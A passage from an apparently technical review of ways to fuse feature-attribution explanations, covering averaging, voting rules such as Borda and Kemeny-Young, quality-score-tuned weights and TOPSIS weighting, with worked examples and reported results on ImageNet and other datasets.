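Three different single methods each ranked first on at least one of the five networks, and the fused maps matched or beat the best single method on all five. The gain ranged from more than three points on ResNet101 to almost nothing on ResNet50, where AGG-Mean only tied. The decomposition implies only that a fused map will improve on the typical member, so beating the best member suggests that some of the members' defects cancel.

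This score is not a squared distance from a correct explanation, so the decomposition does not strictly apply to it. The best single method on ResNet50 was guided backpropagation. Its maps depend little on the model, which raises doubts about what the test measures.

On two sets of small, simple images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothing), the fused maps did about as well as the best single methods. The test removed random groups of pixels and correlated the drop in the model's output with the sum of those pixels' scores. AGG-Mean and AGG-Var scored highest on FashionMNIST, while AGG-Mean and guided backpropagation scored highest on MNIST. Rieger and Hansen suggest that methods are less uncertain on easy tasks, which leaves less error for averaging to remove.

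They also compared the maps with the areas that ten people had marked as relevant on 90 images. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps of the same shape, was 0.66 to 0.68 for AGG-Var on three networks and 0.60 to 0.65 for the best single method on each. This lead is uncertain because the standard errors were as large as 0.05. A network also need not rely on the areas that people mark.

Averaging only SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM gave a similarity of 0.65 to 0.70, higher than the five-member AGG-Mean on all three networks. Adding the three weaker members lowered the similarity. Rieger and Hansen weight all members equally because they assume all are equally good estimators, but this result suggests that some are better than others. Other researchers address this by setting the weights with quality scores.

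### Later comparisons of averages

*NormEnsembleXAI* separates the effect of normalisation from that of the combining function. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues fused twelve explanation methods for the network ResNet-18, using 500 photographs from 50 classes. They used three normalisations with four combining functions: the average, the maximum, the minimum and the score with the largest absolute value.

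The second normalisation is a "robust" version of the first, standardisation. It subtracts the median and divides by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the scores. The third, second-moment scaling, divides by the standard deviation without subtracting anything, so it preserves signs. All three use constants computed from the whole dataset, so an image with unusually high scores still has unusually high scores after normalisation.

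The results were evaluated on five measures. Pixel-flipping tests faithfulness, and class overlap compares the map for the predicted class with the map for another class. Instability measures how fast the map changes when the input changes. Sparseness is high when a few pixels account for most of the score, and localisation is the share of images in which the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object.

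| Explanation | Pixel-flipping (lower is better) | Class overlap (lower) | Instability (lower) | Sparseness (higher) | Localisation (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean result of the twelve members | 0.051 | 0.367 | 0.549 | 0.553 | 0.72 |
| Average, standardised | 0.023 | 0.107 | 0.325 | 0.462 | 0.79 |
| Average, second-moment scaling | 0.023 | 0.167 | 0.314 | 0.469 | 0.79 |
| Average, robust standardisation | 0.061 | 0.344 | 1.064 | 0.728 | 0.70 |
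| Maximum, standardised | 0.022 | 0.590 | 0.207 | 0.359 | 0.67 |
| Minimum, standardised | 0.058 | 0.631 | 0.184 | 0.304 | 0.64 |

Averaging with standardisation or second-moment scaling beat the typical member on every measure except sparseness, because a fused map includes pixels from many members. The gains depended on the normalisation. Replacing the mean and standard deviation with the median and interquartile range removed most of them and made the maps more than three times as unstable.

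The maximum matched the average on pixel-flipping and was more stable, but its maps for different classes were far more alike. One likely reason is that the maximum keeps whatever any member method highlights, and the twelve methods included guided backpropagation, whose maps barely depend on the class, and deconvolution, which is similar.

Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues compared fused maps with their member methods on five measures. On each measure, at least one member beat every fused map. A different member won each time, so they recommend fusion for its acceptable performance across all five measures. This is a weaker claim than the one Rieger and Hansen make for ImageNet, where the fused map beat or tied every member on the same score.

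Tětková and colleagues tested averaging on less standard images, of barley grains. Their networks detect pink fusarium and skinned grains, which have lost part of their husk, with about 96 per cent accuracy. They mapped the scores from each of 13 methods to a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before fusing them. This keeps the order of the pixels but gives every map the same share of high, middling and low scores. Dividing each map by its sum leaves some maps much more concentrated than others.

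Tětková and colleagues then ranked the 13 methods and the mean map by combining many measures of robustness, faithfulness and agreement with human annotations. The mean map came ninth of 14 for pink fusarium and seventh for skinned grains. One version of LRP came first for both defects, but another, with different propagation rules, came second to last for skinned grains, so choosing LRP would not have guaranteed a high-ranking method. The researchers think the mean map ranked low partly because it lacked results on some measures and they replaced the missing results with median values.

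The mean map's results varied across individual measures. When the test removed whole segments and the colours were pooled by their mean, the mean map came third for both defects, behind LIME and SHAP, which score segments directly. When the test replaced single pixels, the mean map scored 0.497 for skinned grains, worse than the 13 members' average of 0.579. The decomposition rules out such a result for squared error, but that guarantee does not extend to tests that remove pixels and measure the output. Tětková and colleagues consider the mean map a relatively safe choice when there is no time to evaluate each method, because it beats a randomly chosen method on many of their measures.

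Fusing also does not necessarily make explanations more stable. Vascotto and colleagues combined DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and LRP for networks trained on tabular data, and measured how similar the feature rankings were for nearby inputs with the same predicted class. On the Adult dataset of census records, the fused explanation was more stable than some of its members and less stable than others. If the members were about equally noisy and fluctuated independently, their average should be more stable than any of them.

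### Treating methods as voters

Voting avoids the problem of units by using only the order of the features. Each method ranks the features, and a voting rule merges the rankings into one. But a ranking does not record whether the first feature scored slightly or much higher than the second.

Xu and colleagues compare four rules:

- **Borda count** gives points for each position. In the version used by *Ensemble Interpretation* (2023), the top one of $n$ features gets $n$ points, the next gets $n-1$ and the last gets 1. The feature with the most points wins.
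- **Kemeny-Young** looks for the ranking that conflicts with the ballots least. It counts, over all pairs of features and all ballots, how often a ballot puts the pair in the opposite order.
- **The Schulze method** compares features in pairs and resolves cycles through chains of victories. A chain is as strong as its weakest victory, and A ranks above B if the strongest chain from A to B beats the strongest chain from B to A.
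- **Reciprocal rank fusion** gives a feature $1/(k + r)$ points for rank $r$ on a ballot and adds up the points. The constant $k$ is usually 60.

If three methods rank the features A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, then A beats both B and C by three votes to two, and B beats C by five votes to none.

| Rule | Working | Fused ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | A 11 points, B 12, C 7 | B, A, C |
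| Kemeny-Young | 4 conflicts for A, B, C; 5 for B, A, C; 6 for B, C, A | A, B, C |
| Schulze | A wins both its pairs, B beats C | A, B, C |
| Reciprocal rank fusion, $k = 60$ | A 0.0809, B 0.0812, C 0.0799 | B, A, C |

Most methods rank A first, but the other two rank it last. Borda penalizes A heavily for those two last places, while Kemeny-Young and Schulze count only how many methods rank A above each rival. In this example, reciprocal rank fusion picks A if $k$ is below 1 and B if it is above 1.

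*Explainable AI Insights for Symbolic Computation* (2023) merges feature rankings from four models with the Dowdall rule, which is the same formula with $k = 0$, rather than the Borda count, because under Borda a feature that three models rank first and one ranks last would rank too low for the paper's purpose.

The result also depends on which methods vote. Suppose the two methods that rank A last are gradient times input and LRP with the basic rule, which are the same calculation on some networks. Removing one of them leaves three ballots against one. A then gets 10 Borda points and B gets 9, so the winner changes from B to A even though the removed ballot only duplicated one that remains.

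Schulze's chains matter when the pairwise results form a cycle. With nine methods, A might beat B by 7 to 2, B beat C by 6 to 3 and C beat A by 5 to 4. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of 6, while C's direct victory over A has a strength of 5, so A ranks above C. Similar comparisons give the final order A, B, C.

#### The noise that each rule assumes

Voting rules have a statistical justification if one true ranking exists and the ballots are noisy copies of it. Xu and colleagues write this assumption as

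$$P(\pi \mid \pi^*) \propto \exp\big(-\gamma\, d(\pi, \pi^*)\big),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the true ranking, $\pi$ is a ballot and $d$ is the distance between them. A larger $\gamma$ means less noise. The true ranking itself is the most likely ballot, and probability falls exponentially with distance.

If the ballots are independent, their joint probability is the product of these terms, which depends on the sum of the distances. The most probable true ranking is therefore the one with the smallest total distance to the ballots. If $d$ counts pairs in opposite order, this is the Kemeny-Young ranking. In the example with five ballots, the ranking A, B, C has a total distance of 4 and the ranking B, A, C has 5, so the ballots are $e^\gamma$ times as probable if A, B, C is the true ranking as they are if B, A, C is. If $d$ adds up squared differences in rank instead, the most probable ranking is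 the Borda order.

The two rules correspond to different kinds of error, so choosing between them means assuming something about how explanation methods go wrong. Neither rule suits a case where half the methods measure slopes and half measure contributions, because the ballots would then cluster around two rankings instead of one.

*Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo, 2025) compares voting rules on tabular credit and health data. The votes are rankings from LIME, SHAP and Anchor, which explains a prediction with an if-then rule, and they are weighted by quality scores. A weighted sum of points beat the Condorcet rule, which relies on pairwise wins, but this comparison used only five predictions per dataset.

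Much of the difference came from the complexity score, on which the Condorcet explanation was last on all five datasets. But for rankings without ties, that score is the same for any order of the features, so it can distinguish the rules only by the ties they produce. SHAP on its own had the best average rank for stability on every dataset, ahead of both kinds of fused explanation.

### Testing the noise assumption

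Xu and colleagues examined whether voting works better when the ballots fit the assumed noise. They explained two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, on ImageNet and three sets of medical images. The ten methods were:

- the plain gradient, gradient times input, guided backpropagation and deconvolution
- Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT
- occlusion and feature ablation, which also removes features
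- Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP.

Each method ranked patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and the goal was to find the 20 most important ones.

Because the true ranking is unknown, Xu and colleagues measure each explanation's distance from the fused ranking instead. They fuse the first $n$ explanations and compute these distances on many images. They then check whether the distances follow the assumed exponential form with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which is based on the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They use the smallest $n$ that passes the test.

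To judge the results, they masked the top 20 patches with the average colour of the dataset. The table gives two of their scores, with the unfiltered result before the arrow and the filtered result after it. Fidelity is based on classification accuracy after masking, and consistency is based on how often the predicted class changes. Lower is better for both. All results are for ResNet-18. DermaMNIST contains images of skin conditions.

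| Explanation | ImageNet fidelity | ImageNet consistency | DermaMNIST fidelity | DermaMNIST consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Simple average | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Borda count | 0.35 → 0.31 | 0.43 → 0.37 | 0.51 → 0.49 | 0.59 → 0.55 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion | 0.37 → 0.30 | 0.45 → 0.37 | 0.53 → 0.48 | 0.61 → 0.54 |
| Schulze | 0.39 → 0.31 | 0.47 → 0.37 | 0.55 → 0.49 | 0.66 → 0.55 |
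| Kemeny-Young | 0.35 → 0.32 | 0.42 → 0.43 | 0.51 → 0.49 | 0.58 → 0.57 |

On ImageNet, every unfiltered combination had worse fidelity than the best single method, and every filtered vote had better fidelity. On DermaMNIST, Borda and Kemeny-Young had slightly better fidelity than the best single method even without filtering, and filtering increased the difference. The best single method is a demanding standard because a user usually doesn't know in advance which one it is.

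The simple average did worse than the best single method in all four columns, whereas AGG-Mean had matched or beaten the best single method on all five networks. Xu and colleagues used neither Grad-CAM nor SmoothGrad, which were the best single methods on four of Rieger and Hansen's five networks. They also tested only the top 20 patches, while Rieger and Hansen removed all the segments in order. Averaging may therefore help with some sets of methods and some tests and hurt with others.

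The results for filtering are also mixed. No fused ranking matched the best single method on ImageNet consistency, and filtering made Kemeny-Young slightly worse. When random black and white dots were added to DermaMNIST images, fidelity worsened by 0.033 for the best single method and by between 0.066 and 0.099 for the filtered votes. Filtering increased this loss for Borda and Schulze. The table has no error bars, and many of its differences are only a few hundredths.

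Xu and colleagues also trained models on separate parts of the data to make the models' explanations more independent, but found no meaningful difference in the fused results. They conclude that independence matters less than the form of the noise. However, the experiment changed how independent the models were and did not remove errors that the explanation methods share.

The filter can miss a mistake that most members share, because it uses the fused ranking in place of the true one. The fused ranking repeats the mistake, and the members' distances from that ranking can still have the right distribution. Xu and colleagues also do not specify how they order the explanations before taking the first $n$. If they order them by masking score, the filtered vote starts with the methods that do best on the same test later used to evaluate it, and part of its advantage would come from choosing good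 members.

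## The view that fusion should be tuned to quality scores

Averaging and voting are based on the assumption that a prediction has one correct explanation, which nobody can observe. Some researchers drop this assumption and choose a measurable property, such as how well an attribution predicts the effect of blurring part of an image. They then weight the member methods so that the fused explanation does better on that property than the alternatives.

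In *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) worked out this idea for a whole class of quality scores. For every prediction, their method calculates new weights to find the weighted average of the member attributions that scores best on the chosen test. This gives the result a clear definition, which is a reply to the objection that an average of different methods has no specific meaning.

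### Quality scores as squared errors

The scores in this class have the form

$$Q(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\|\gamma_1 \phi - \gamma_2\|^2\big].$$

The matrix $\gamma_1$ extracts a quantity from the attribution $\phi$, and $\gamma_2$ is the value this quantity should have. Both vary from one random trial to the next. $Q$ is the mean squared error over the trials, so a lower $Q$ is better.

Infidelity fits this form directly. In each trial, Decker and colleagues blur a random fifth of the image. The row vector $\gamma_1$ has ones in the blurred area and zeros elsewhere, so $\gamma_1\phi$ is the sum of the attribution's scores inside that area. The target $\gamma_2$ is how much the class score falls after blurring. Because this target is measured from the model's output, the correct attribution doesn't need to be known.

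For average sensitivity, each trial adds a little random noise to the image. $\gamma_1$ leaves the attribution unchanged, and $\gamma_2$ is the attribution for the noisy image. When several methods are fused, the target also depends on the weights, because the noisy image's attribution is fused with the same weights. The method still works because the score is still the squared length of a weighted sum, here of the changes in the members' attributions.

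Decker and colleagues write several other properties in the same form, but some work less well than others. Localisation is easy, with $\gamma_2$ as a map of where the object is. Their complexity score caps each pixel's score at a threshold before squaring it. Which pixels reach the cap depends on the weights, so the complexity score is not quadratic in the weights. Their randomisation score rewards attributions that change when the network's own weights are scrambled, which puts a minus sign in front of the squared distance. This makes the problem non-convex, so the solver they use for the other scores does not apply.

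### Finding the best weights

Let $e_i = \gamma_1\phi^{(i)} - \gamma_2$ be the error of member $i$ in one trial. The weights $\omega_i$ are convex, meaning that they are not negative and sum to one, so the error of the fused explanation is the weighted average of the members' errors. Its score is therefore

$$Q(\phi^\omega) = \omega^\top M \omega, \qquad M_{ij} = \mathbb{E}[e_i \cdot e_j].$$

The diagonal of $M$ contains the members' own scores. An off-diagonal entry is large if two members tend to make large errors in the same direction, and negative if their errors tend to cancel. Minimising $\omega^\top M \omega$ over convex weights is a quadratic programme, a standard problem that solvers handle quickly without getting stuck in a local minimum.

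Suppose two methods have the error matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| Weights | Working | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | first method alone | 4 |
| 0, 1 | second method alone | 2 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 · 4 + 2 · 0.25 · 1 + 0.25 · 2 | 2 |
| 0.25, 0.75 | 0.0625 · 4 + 2 · 0.1875 · 1 + 0.5625 · 2 | 1.75 |

The plain average only ties with the better method, but the best weights improve on both. The worse method still gets a quarter of the weight because its errors have little in common with those of the better one.

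If the off-diagonal entry were 2.5 instead of 1, the plain average would score 2.75, and the best choice would be to give the second method all the weight. In general, fusion improves on the best member only if the off-diagonal entry between it and some other member is smaller than the best member's own score. Otherwise, the quadratic programme gives the best member all the weight.

### What the two theorems guarantee

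The first theorem of Decker and colleagues states that

$$Q(\phi^\omega) = \sum_i \omega_i Q(\phi^{(i)}) - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \omega_i \|\gamma_1(\phi^{(i)} - \phi^\omega)\|^2\Big].$$

This is the decomposition behind plain averaging, but with unequal weights and a measurable target instead of the unknown correct attribution. In the example, the weights 0.25 and 0.75 give a weighted mean score of 2.5. Subtracting the spread of the members around the fused explanation, which is 0.75, leaves 1.75.

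The theorem guarantees only that the fused explanation is no worse than the weighted mean of its members, so it can still be worse than the best member. With an off-diagonal entry of 2.5 and equal weights, for example, the fused explanation scores 2.75, which is better than the members' mean of 3 but worse than the second method's 2. Optimising the weights gives the stronger guarantee that the exact optimum can never be worse than the best member, because the optimisation can put all the weight on that member.

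That guarantee assumes that the user knows $M$ exactly. In practice, the user estimates it from a limited number of trials, and weights that suit those trials may do less well on others. The second theorem bounds the loss. With $k$ members and $m$ trials, the estimated weights $\hat\omega$ satisfy

$$Q(\phi^{\hat\omega}) - \min_\omega Q(\phi^\omega) \le C\sqrt{\frac{4\log(16k/\delta)}{m}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The loss therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt{m}$, and extra members cost little because $k$ appears only inside the logarithm.

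The bound is too loose to be informative at the settings Decker and colleagues use. With seven members, 50 trials and 95 per cent confidence, the square root is about 0.79. According to their proof, $C$ is at least five times the limit on any member's squared error, so the bound allows a loss of almost four times that limit. But a fused explanation's squared error can never exceed the limit, so the loss can't either. Even with the smallest possible $C$, the bound only becomes informative above about 770 trials. The case for using 50 trials therefore depends on experiments.

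### Experiments on ImageNet

For each of 500 ImageNet photographs, Decker and colleagues calculated the weights from 50 trials and evaluated the result on 200 new trials. For faithfulness, they fused Grad-SHAP, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM. The table shows the infidelity on five networks, of which DeiT and Swin-T are transformers. The values are comparable only within a row.

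| Network | Best single method | Plain mean | Tuned for faithfulness and robustness | Tuned for faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | SmoothGrad, 2.604 | 2.661 | 2.514 | 2.390 |
| ResNet18 | SmoothGrad, 2.916 | 2.928 | 2.729 | 2.595 |
| MobileNetV2 | Grad-CAM, 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.467 | 0.443 |
| DeiT | Grad-CAM, 0.385 | 0.449 | 0.339 | 0.335 |
| Swin-T | SmoothGrad, 0.367 | 0.377 | 0.341 | 0.335 |

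The plain mean was worse than the best single method on every network. On trials not used for tuning, the explanation tuned for faithfulness was 7 to 13 per cent better than the best single method, so the weights generalised. Tuning also helped on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and on three sets of medical images. Three different member methods each had the lowest infidelity among the members on at least one of these four datasets, and the tuned explanation beat all of them.

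The tuned explanations still predicted the model's behaviour only moderately well. The correlation between their scores in a blurred area and the fall in the model's output was 0.48 on ResNet18, compared with 0.46 for Grad-CAM, and 0.28 on Swin-T, compared with 0.23 for Grad-CAM.

Part of the infidelity comes from the normalisation. Before fusing the attributions, Decker and colleagues take the absolute value of every score and divide by the largest. For example, for $f = 2x_1 - x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ with a zero baseline, the contributions 2 and −1 exactly predict the effect of removing any set of features. After normalisation they become 1 and 0.5, and no rescaling can make the second score predict that the output rises when $x_2$ is removed. Methods with meaningful signs, such as Integrated Gradients, are therefore at a disadvantage in the comparison.

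None of the seven members was designed to minimise this infidelity score, so they are fairly easy to beat on it. A user who only wants low infidelity doesn't need to mix existing methods, because the attribution with the lowest infidelity is the solution of a linear regression that predicts the changes in output from the blurred areas, much like the regressions in LIME and Kernel SHAP.

Such a regression is impractical for single pixels, because 50 trials are far too few to estimate 50,176 scores. Fusing seven methods requires estimating only six weights, since the seventh follows from the other six. But with 100 superpixels and several hundred trials, the direct regression becomes practical, and it would be a stronger baseline than SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM to compare a tuned fusion against.

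### Faithfulness and robustness pull apart

In a second experiment, Decker and colleagues tuned the weights for low average sensitivity. They combined the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and VarGrad, which scores each pixel by the variance of its gradient under noise. The table shows the results for ResNet18, and its two columns come from different sets of methods.

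| Explanation of ResNet18 | Infidelity | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 2.916 | 0.483 |
| Plain mean | 2.928 | 0.529 |
| Tuned for faithfulness | 2.595 | 0.471 |
| Tuned for both | 2.729 | 0.427 |
| Tuned for robustness | 2.956 | 0.410 |

Each tuned explanation was best on its own target, but tuning for robustness gave slightly worse infidelity than plain averaging, and tuning for faithfulness gave worse sensitivity. On MobileNetV2, the average sensitivity was 0.792 for the explanation tuned for faithfulness and 0.586 for the plain mean.

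Users who care about both properties can add the two error matrices and solve a single quadratic programme. Decker and colleagues recommend this as the default. They divide each matrix by its overall size so that neither dominates, then weight them equally. Someone who values faithfulness more can give its matrix a larger factor, but the mathematics cannot determine how much larger it should be.

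Tuning only for low sensitivity is also risky because it can favour methods that don't reflect the model. An attribution method that gives every image the same map has zero sensitivity, so the optimiser would give it all the weight if it were among the members. On VGG16, AlexNet and ResNet18, the individual method with the lowest average sensitivity was guided backpropagation, whose maps depend little on the model.

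Tuning for robustness also takes much longer than tuning for faithfulness. On ResNet18, finding the weights took 0.75 seconds per image for faithfulness and 7.5 seconds for robustness. On DenseNet121, the times were 1.5 and 37 seconds. The infidelity trials only rerun the network on blurred images, whereas every sensitivity trial recomputes all seven attributions.

### Results on scores outside the tuning

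A tuned explanation might do well only on the score that determined its weights. Decker and colleagues checked this on ResNet18 by replacing the blurring with zeros or the image's mean colour, while keeping the weights tuned on blurring. The tuned explanation still had lower infidelity than the best single method, at 2.82 versus 3.14 with zeros and 2.78 versus 3.10 with the mean colour. The explanations tuned for robustness also had the best results on three other measures of stability.

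A larger change gave a less clear result. ROAD (Remove and Debias) removes the pixels that an attribution ranks highest, replaces them with noisy estimates from the surrounding pixels, and measures how far the network's confidence in the correct class falls. The table shows the average change in confidence after removing between 10 and 90 per cent of the pixels, and a more negative number is better.

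| Explanation of ResNet18 | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|
| Tuned for robustness | −10.37 |
| Tuned for both | −10.25 |
| VarGrad | −9.84 |
| Guided backpropagation | −9.77 |
| Plain mean | −9.57 |
| Tuned for faithfulness | −9.50 |

The explanation tuned for faithfulness did worse on this faithfulness test than the plain mean and two of the methods it combines. The explanation tuned only for robustness did best. This may be because infidelity tests random areas of the image, most of which contain both important and unimportant pixels, while ROAD depends on the order of the pixels and starts with the highest-ranked ones. A user who tunes for "faithfulness" gets an explanation that is faithful by one particular score.

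### Weights that change from image to image

For most methods, the weights covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1 over the 500 images, and the methods given the most weight differed between networks. Decker and colleagues take this as evidence that no single method can explain every prediction faithfully. In their examples, the optimiser sometimes combines maps that highlight different parts of an object and sometimes gives no weight to maps that look corrupted.

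Some of the variation could also be noise. If two members make nearly the same errors, very different weights give nearly the same score. For example, if both members score 2 and their off-diagonal entry is 1.9, equal weights score 1.95, only 2.5 per cent lower than either member alone. With differences this small, 50 random trials may push the solution towards putting all the weight on either member. Recalculating the weights for the same image with fresh trials would show how much of the variation is real.

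The variation makes explanations of different images hard to compare. One heat map may be almost entirely Grad-CAM, with its coarse cells, and the next almost entirely SmoothGrad. A difference between the two could come from the model or from the fusion weights.

The number and type of methods combined had only a modest effect on infidelity. Combining DeepLIFT and VarGrad gave an infidelity of 2.69 on 100 images. Adding guided backpropagation lowered it to 2.46, and adding four more methods lowered it only to 2.43. Combining three gradient methods with LIME, Shapley values and feature ablation gave 2.76, compared with 2.82 for the gradient methods alone and 2.92 for the other three alone.

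Tuned weights can also combine several versions of one method, which avoids much of the problem of mixing different questions. Decker and colleagues fused six versions of LIME, using two ways of dividing the image and three strengths of the penalty that limits the number of non-zero scores. They compared images in which the object filled less than 20 per cent of the picture with those in which it filled more than 60 per cent. For small objects, the optimiser gave significantly more weight to the versions with the strongest penalty, although it had no information about object size. Without tuning, the user would have had to guess the penalty strength.

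### Weighting members by their own scores

A simpler design scores each member separately and gives better members more weight. Bobek, Bałaga and Nalepa (2021), in *Towards Model-Agnostic Ensemble Explanations*, use three scores:

- Consistency measures how similar a method's explanations are for different models that are all accurate.
- Stability measures how similar its explanations are for neighbouring inputs.
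- The area under the loss curve measures how much accuracy falls when features are disturbed, starting with those that the method ranks as least important. A small area is good.

The user decides how much each score matters, and a weighted sum of the scores gives each member $m$ an ensemble score $E_m$. The fused explanation is

$$\phi = \frac{\sum_m E_m\, s_m\, \phi^{(m)}}{\sum_m E_m},$$

where $s_m$ puts the members on a common scale. This works with any score, including ones that are not squared errors. The user has to supply the importance of each score and, for consistency, several trained models.

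This design is weak because it uses only the diagonal of the error matrix. In the example with scores of 4 and 2, weights inversely proportional to the scores are 1/3 and 2/3. If the off-diagonal entry is 1, the fused score is 1.78, close to the optimum of 1.75. If the entry is 2.5, the fused score is 2.44, which is worse than the better method's score of 2. The members' own scores are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell the cases apart.

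Bobek and colleagues tested the design with LIME and SHAP on an artificial dataset. Giving consistency most of the weight improved it. When they emphasised stability instead, only some explanations became more stable than SHAP's, and stability over the whole dataset stayed the same or got worse.

They explain that combining stable explanations need not give a stable result, because the weights differ between neighbouring inputs. Suppose two methods always give a feature the scores 0.2 and 0.8. With weights of 0.25 and 0.75, the fused score is 0.65. If the weights are swapped for a neighbouring input, the fused score is 0.35, although neither method's scores changed. The same could happen with Decker and colleagues' method. Their sensitivity score applies one set of weights to an image and its noisy copies, but a user who explained a noisy copy from scratch would get new weights.

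Bobek and colleagues also fused SHAP, LIME and Anchor for a classifier of facial expressions and found that the quality scores varied little between images. They varied little because most superpixels have attribution scores near zero under any method. If two explanations of 100 superpixels agree on 95 and differ by the full range on the other five, their similarity is 0.95. A method with a stability of 0.95 and another with a stability of 1.00 would get weights of 0.49 and 0.51, which is close to a plain average.

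Chatterjee and colleagues take the weights for their vote among LIME, SHAP and Anchor from decision theory. Their procedure scores each member's ranking for complexity, stability and faithfulness, which produces a table of three methods by three scores. TOPSIS, one of the two weighting methods they prefer, then imagines an ideal member with the best value in every column and a worst member with the worst value in every column. If $S^+$ is a member's distance from the ideal and $S^-$ its distance from the worst, its weight is

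$$\frac{S^-}{S^+ + S^-}.$$

Each feature then gets $1/r^2$ points for its rank $r$ in each member's ranking, multiplied by that member's weight, and the totals determine the fused ranking.

TOPSIS rates members only relative to one another. A member that is worst on all three scores gets no weight, even if it is only slightly worse than the others. For example, two members with stabilities of 0.95 and 1.00 and otherwise equal scores would get weights of 0 and 1, whereas proportional weights would be nearly equal. Adding a very poor member can also change the weights of the others, because it moves the worst point.

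The stability score, which needs the most preparation, compares a method's explanation before and after the method is refitted to altered training data. To alter the data realistically, Chatterjee and colleagues train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each record to a few numbers, and swap feature values between records that are close together after compression. For the faithfulness score, they replace one feature at a time with a baseline value and check whether higher-ranked features change the output more, so the score in effect measures agreement with occlusion.

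Chatterjee and colleagues aim for a fused explanation that is never the worst on any score. They compared it with the three methods it combines on ten predictions from each of five datasets, ranking the four explanations from 1 (best) to 4. On German Credit, its average rank with TOPSIS was 1.6 for complexity, 2.4 for stability and 2.1 for faithfulness. On PAKDD2010, another credit dataset, it tied with Anchor for the worst average rank on faithfulness, 3.0. Its lead over the three methods on faithfulness was rarely statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only ten predictions per dataset.

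### Rules borrowed from Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation searches for good settings when each trial takes a lot of time or computation. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and chooses the next trial using an acquisition function, which combines a setting's expected result with the uncertainty about that result.

Mahlau and Nolde (2022), in *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques*, borrow the acquisition functions but not the search. They apply a function once to each pixel, using the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the members' scores. Their most successful rule is

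$$\mu + \varepsilon\sigma, \qquad \varepsilon = -0.5.$$

In a search, $\varepsilon$ is usually positive, to encourage trials where little is known. Mahlau and Nolde make it negative, so that disagreement lowers a pixel's score. With $\varepsilon = -0.5$, a pixel with a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.8 scores 0.7, and ranks below a pixel with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, which scores 0.9.

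They fused seven methods for ResNet-18, including Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, and tested 2,000 images from each dataset. The insertion test adds pixels to a noise image, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and measures the area under the class-score curve, so higher is better. The deletion test replaces pixels with noise in the same order, so lower is better. They chose $\varepsilon$ on ImageNet and used the same value on a dataset of German traffic signs.

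| Rule | ImageNet insertion | ImageNet deletion | Traffic signs insertion | Traffic signs deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.3808 | 0.0296 | 0.6740 | 0.0667 |
| $\mu - 0.5\sigma$ | 0.3896 | 0.0298 | 0.6798 | 0.0657 |
| Probability of improvement | 0.3098 | 0.0304 | 0.6306 | 0.0817 |

The tuned rule beat the average by about 2 per cent on ImageNet insertion and 1 per cent on the traffic signs. Probability of improvement, another acquisition function, did worse than the average on all four tests. In the maps it produces, nearly every pixel is fully on or fully off. This helps a search concentrate on promising settings but leaves the order of the pixels almost undefined.

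This design needs the fewest choices, with only one number to set for the whole dataset. But it cannot drop a bad member. When Mahlau and Nolde added members in order of their insertion score, adding the fourth, fifth and seventh lowered the fused explanation's score. They still recommend using all the members, because the loss was small and finding the best subset takes work.

A genuine Bayesian search for weights would suit scores such as insertion and deletion, which depend on the order of the pixels and cannot be written as a quadratic programme. Bobek and colleagues planned to use a Bayesian optimiser to improve their weights over a whole dataset, but their paper does not include that experiment.

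### Lower sensitivity and lower complexity

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, studied fusion tuned to chosen properties four years before Decker and colleagues did. They prove that the average sensitivity of a mixture of two methods is at most the weighted mean of the two methods' sensitivities. They then look for a single weight to use across the whole dataset and conclude that the best choice is to put all the weight on the less sensitive method.

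That conclusion follows from minimising an upper bound on the sensitivity, not the sensitivity itself. If noise raises a feature's score by 1 under the first method and lowers it by 1 under the second, the equally weighted average of the two scores does not change. The optimum can therefore give weight to both methods, as it does in the quadratic programme.

Complexity behaves differently from sensitivity. Bhatt and colleagues turn the absolute scores into shares and compute their entropy:

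$$-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{|\phi_i|}{\sum_j |\phi_j|}.$$

The entropy is zero when one feature has the entire score and highest when all features have scores of equal magnitude. If two methods give the scores $(-1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, both entropies are zero. Their average, $(-0.5, 0.5)$, has an entropy of $\ln 2$, the maximum for two features, so averaging made the explanation as complex as possible.

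Bhatt and colleagues propose two algorithms to prevent this. The first moves from each member towards the average, and from the average towards each member, changing one feature at a time as long as the complexity falls. It then keeps the simplest point it reached. The second searches the line between every pair of members for the simplest mixture, replaces the members with these mixtures, and repeats.

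If all the scores are positive, entropy is lowest at one end of every line, so the second algorithm returns the simplest member. It can improve on that member only when signs conflict. For example, the scores $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(-0.5, 0.5)$ both have the maximum entropy, but their average, $(0, 0.5)$, has zero entropy. The average is simpler because the feature on which the methods disagree most has dropped out.

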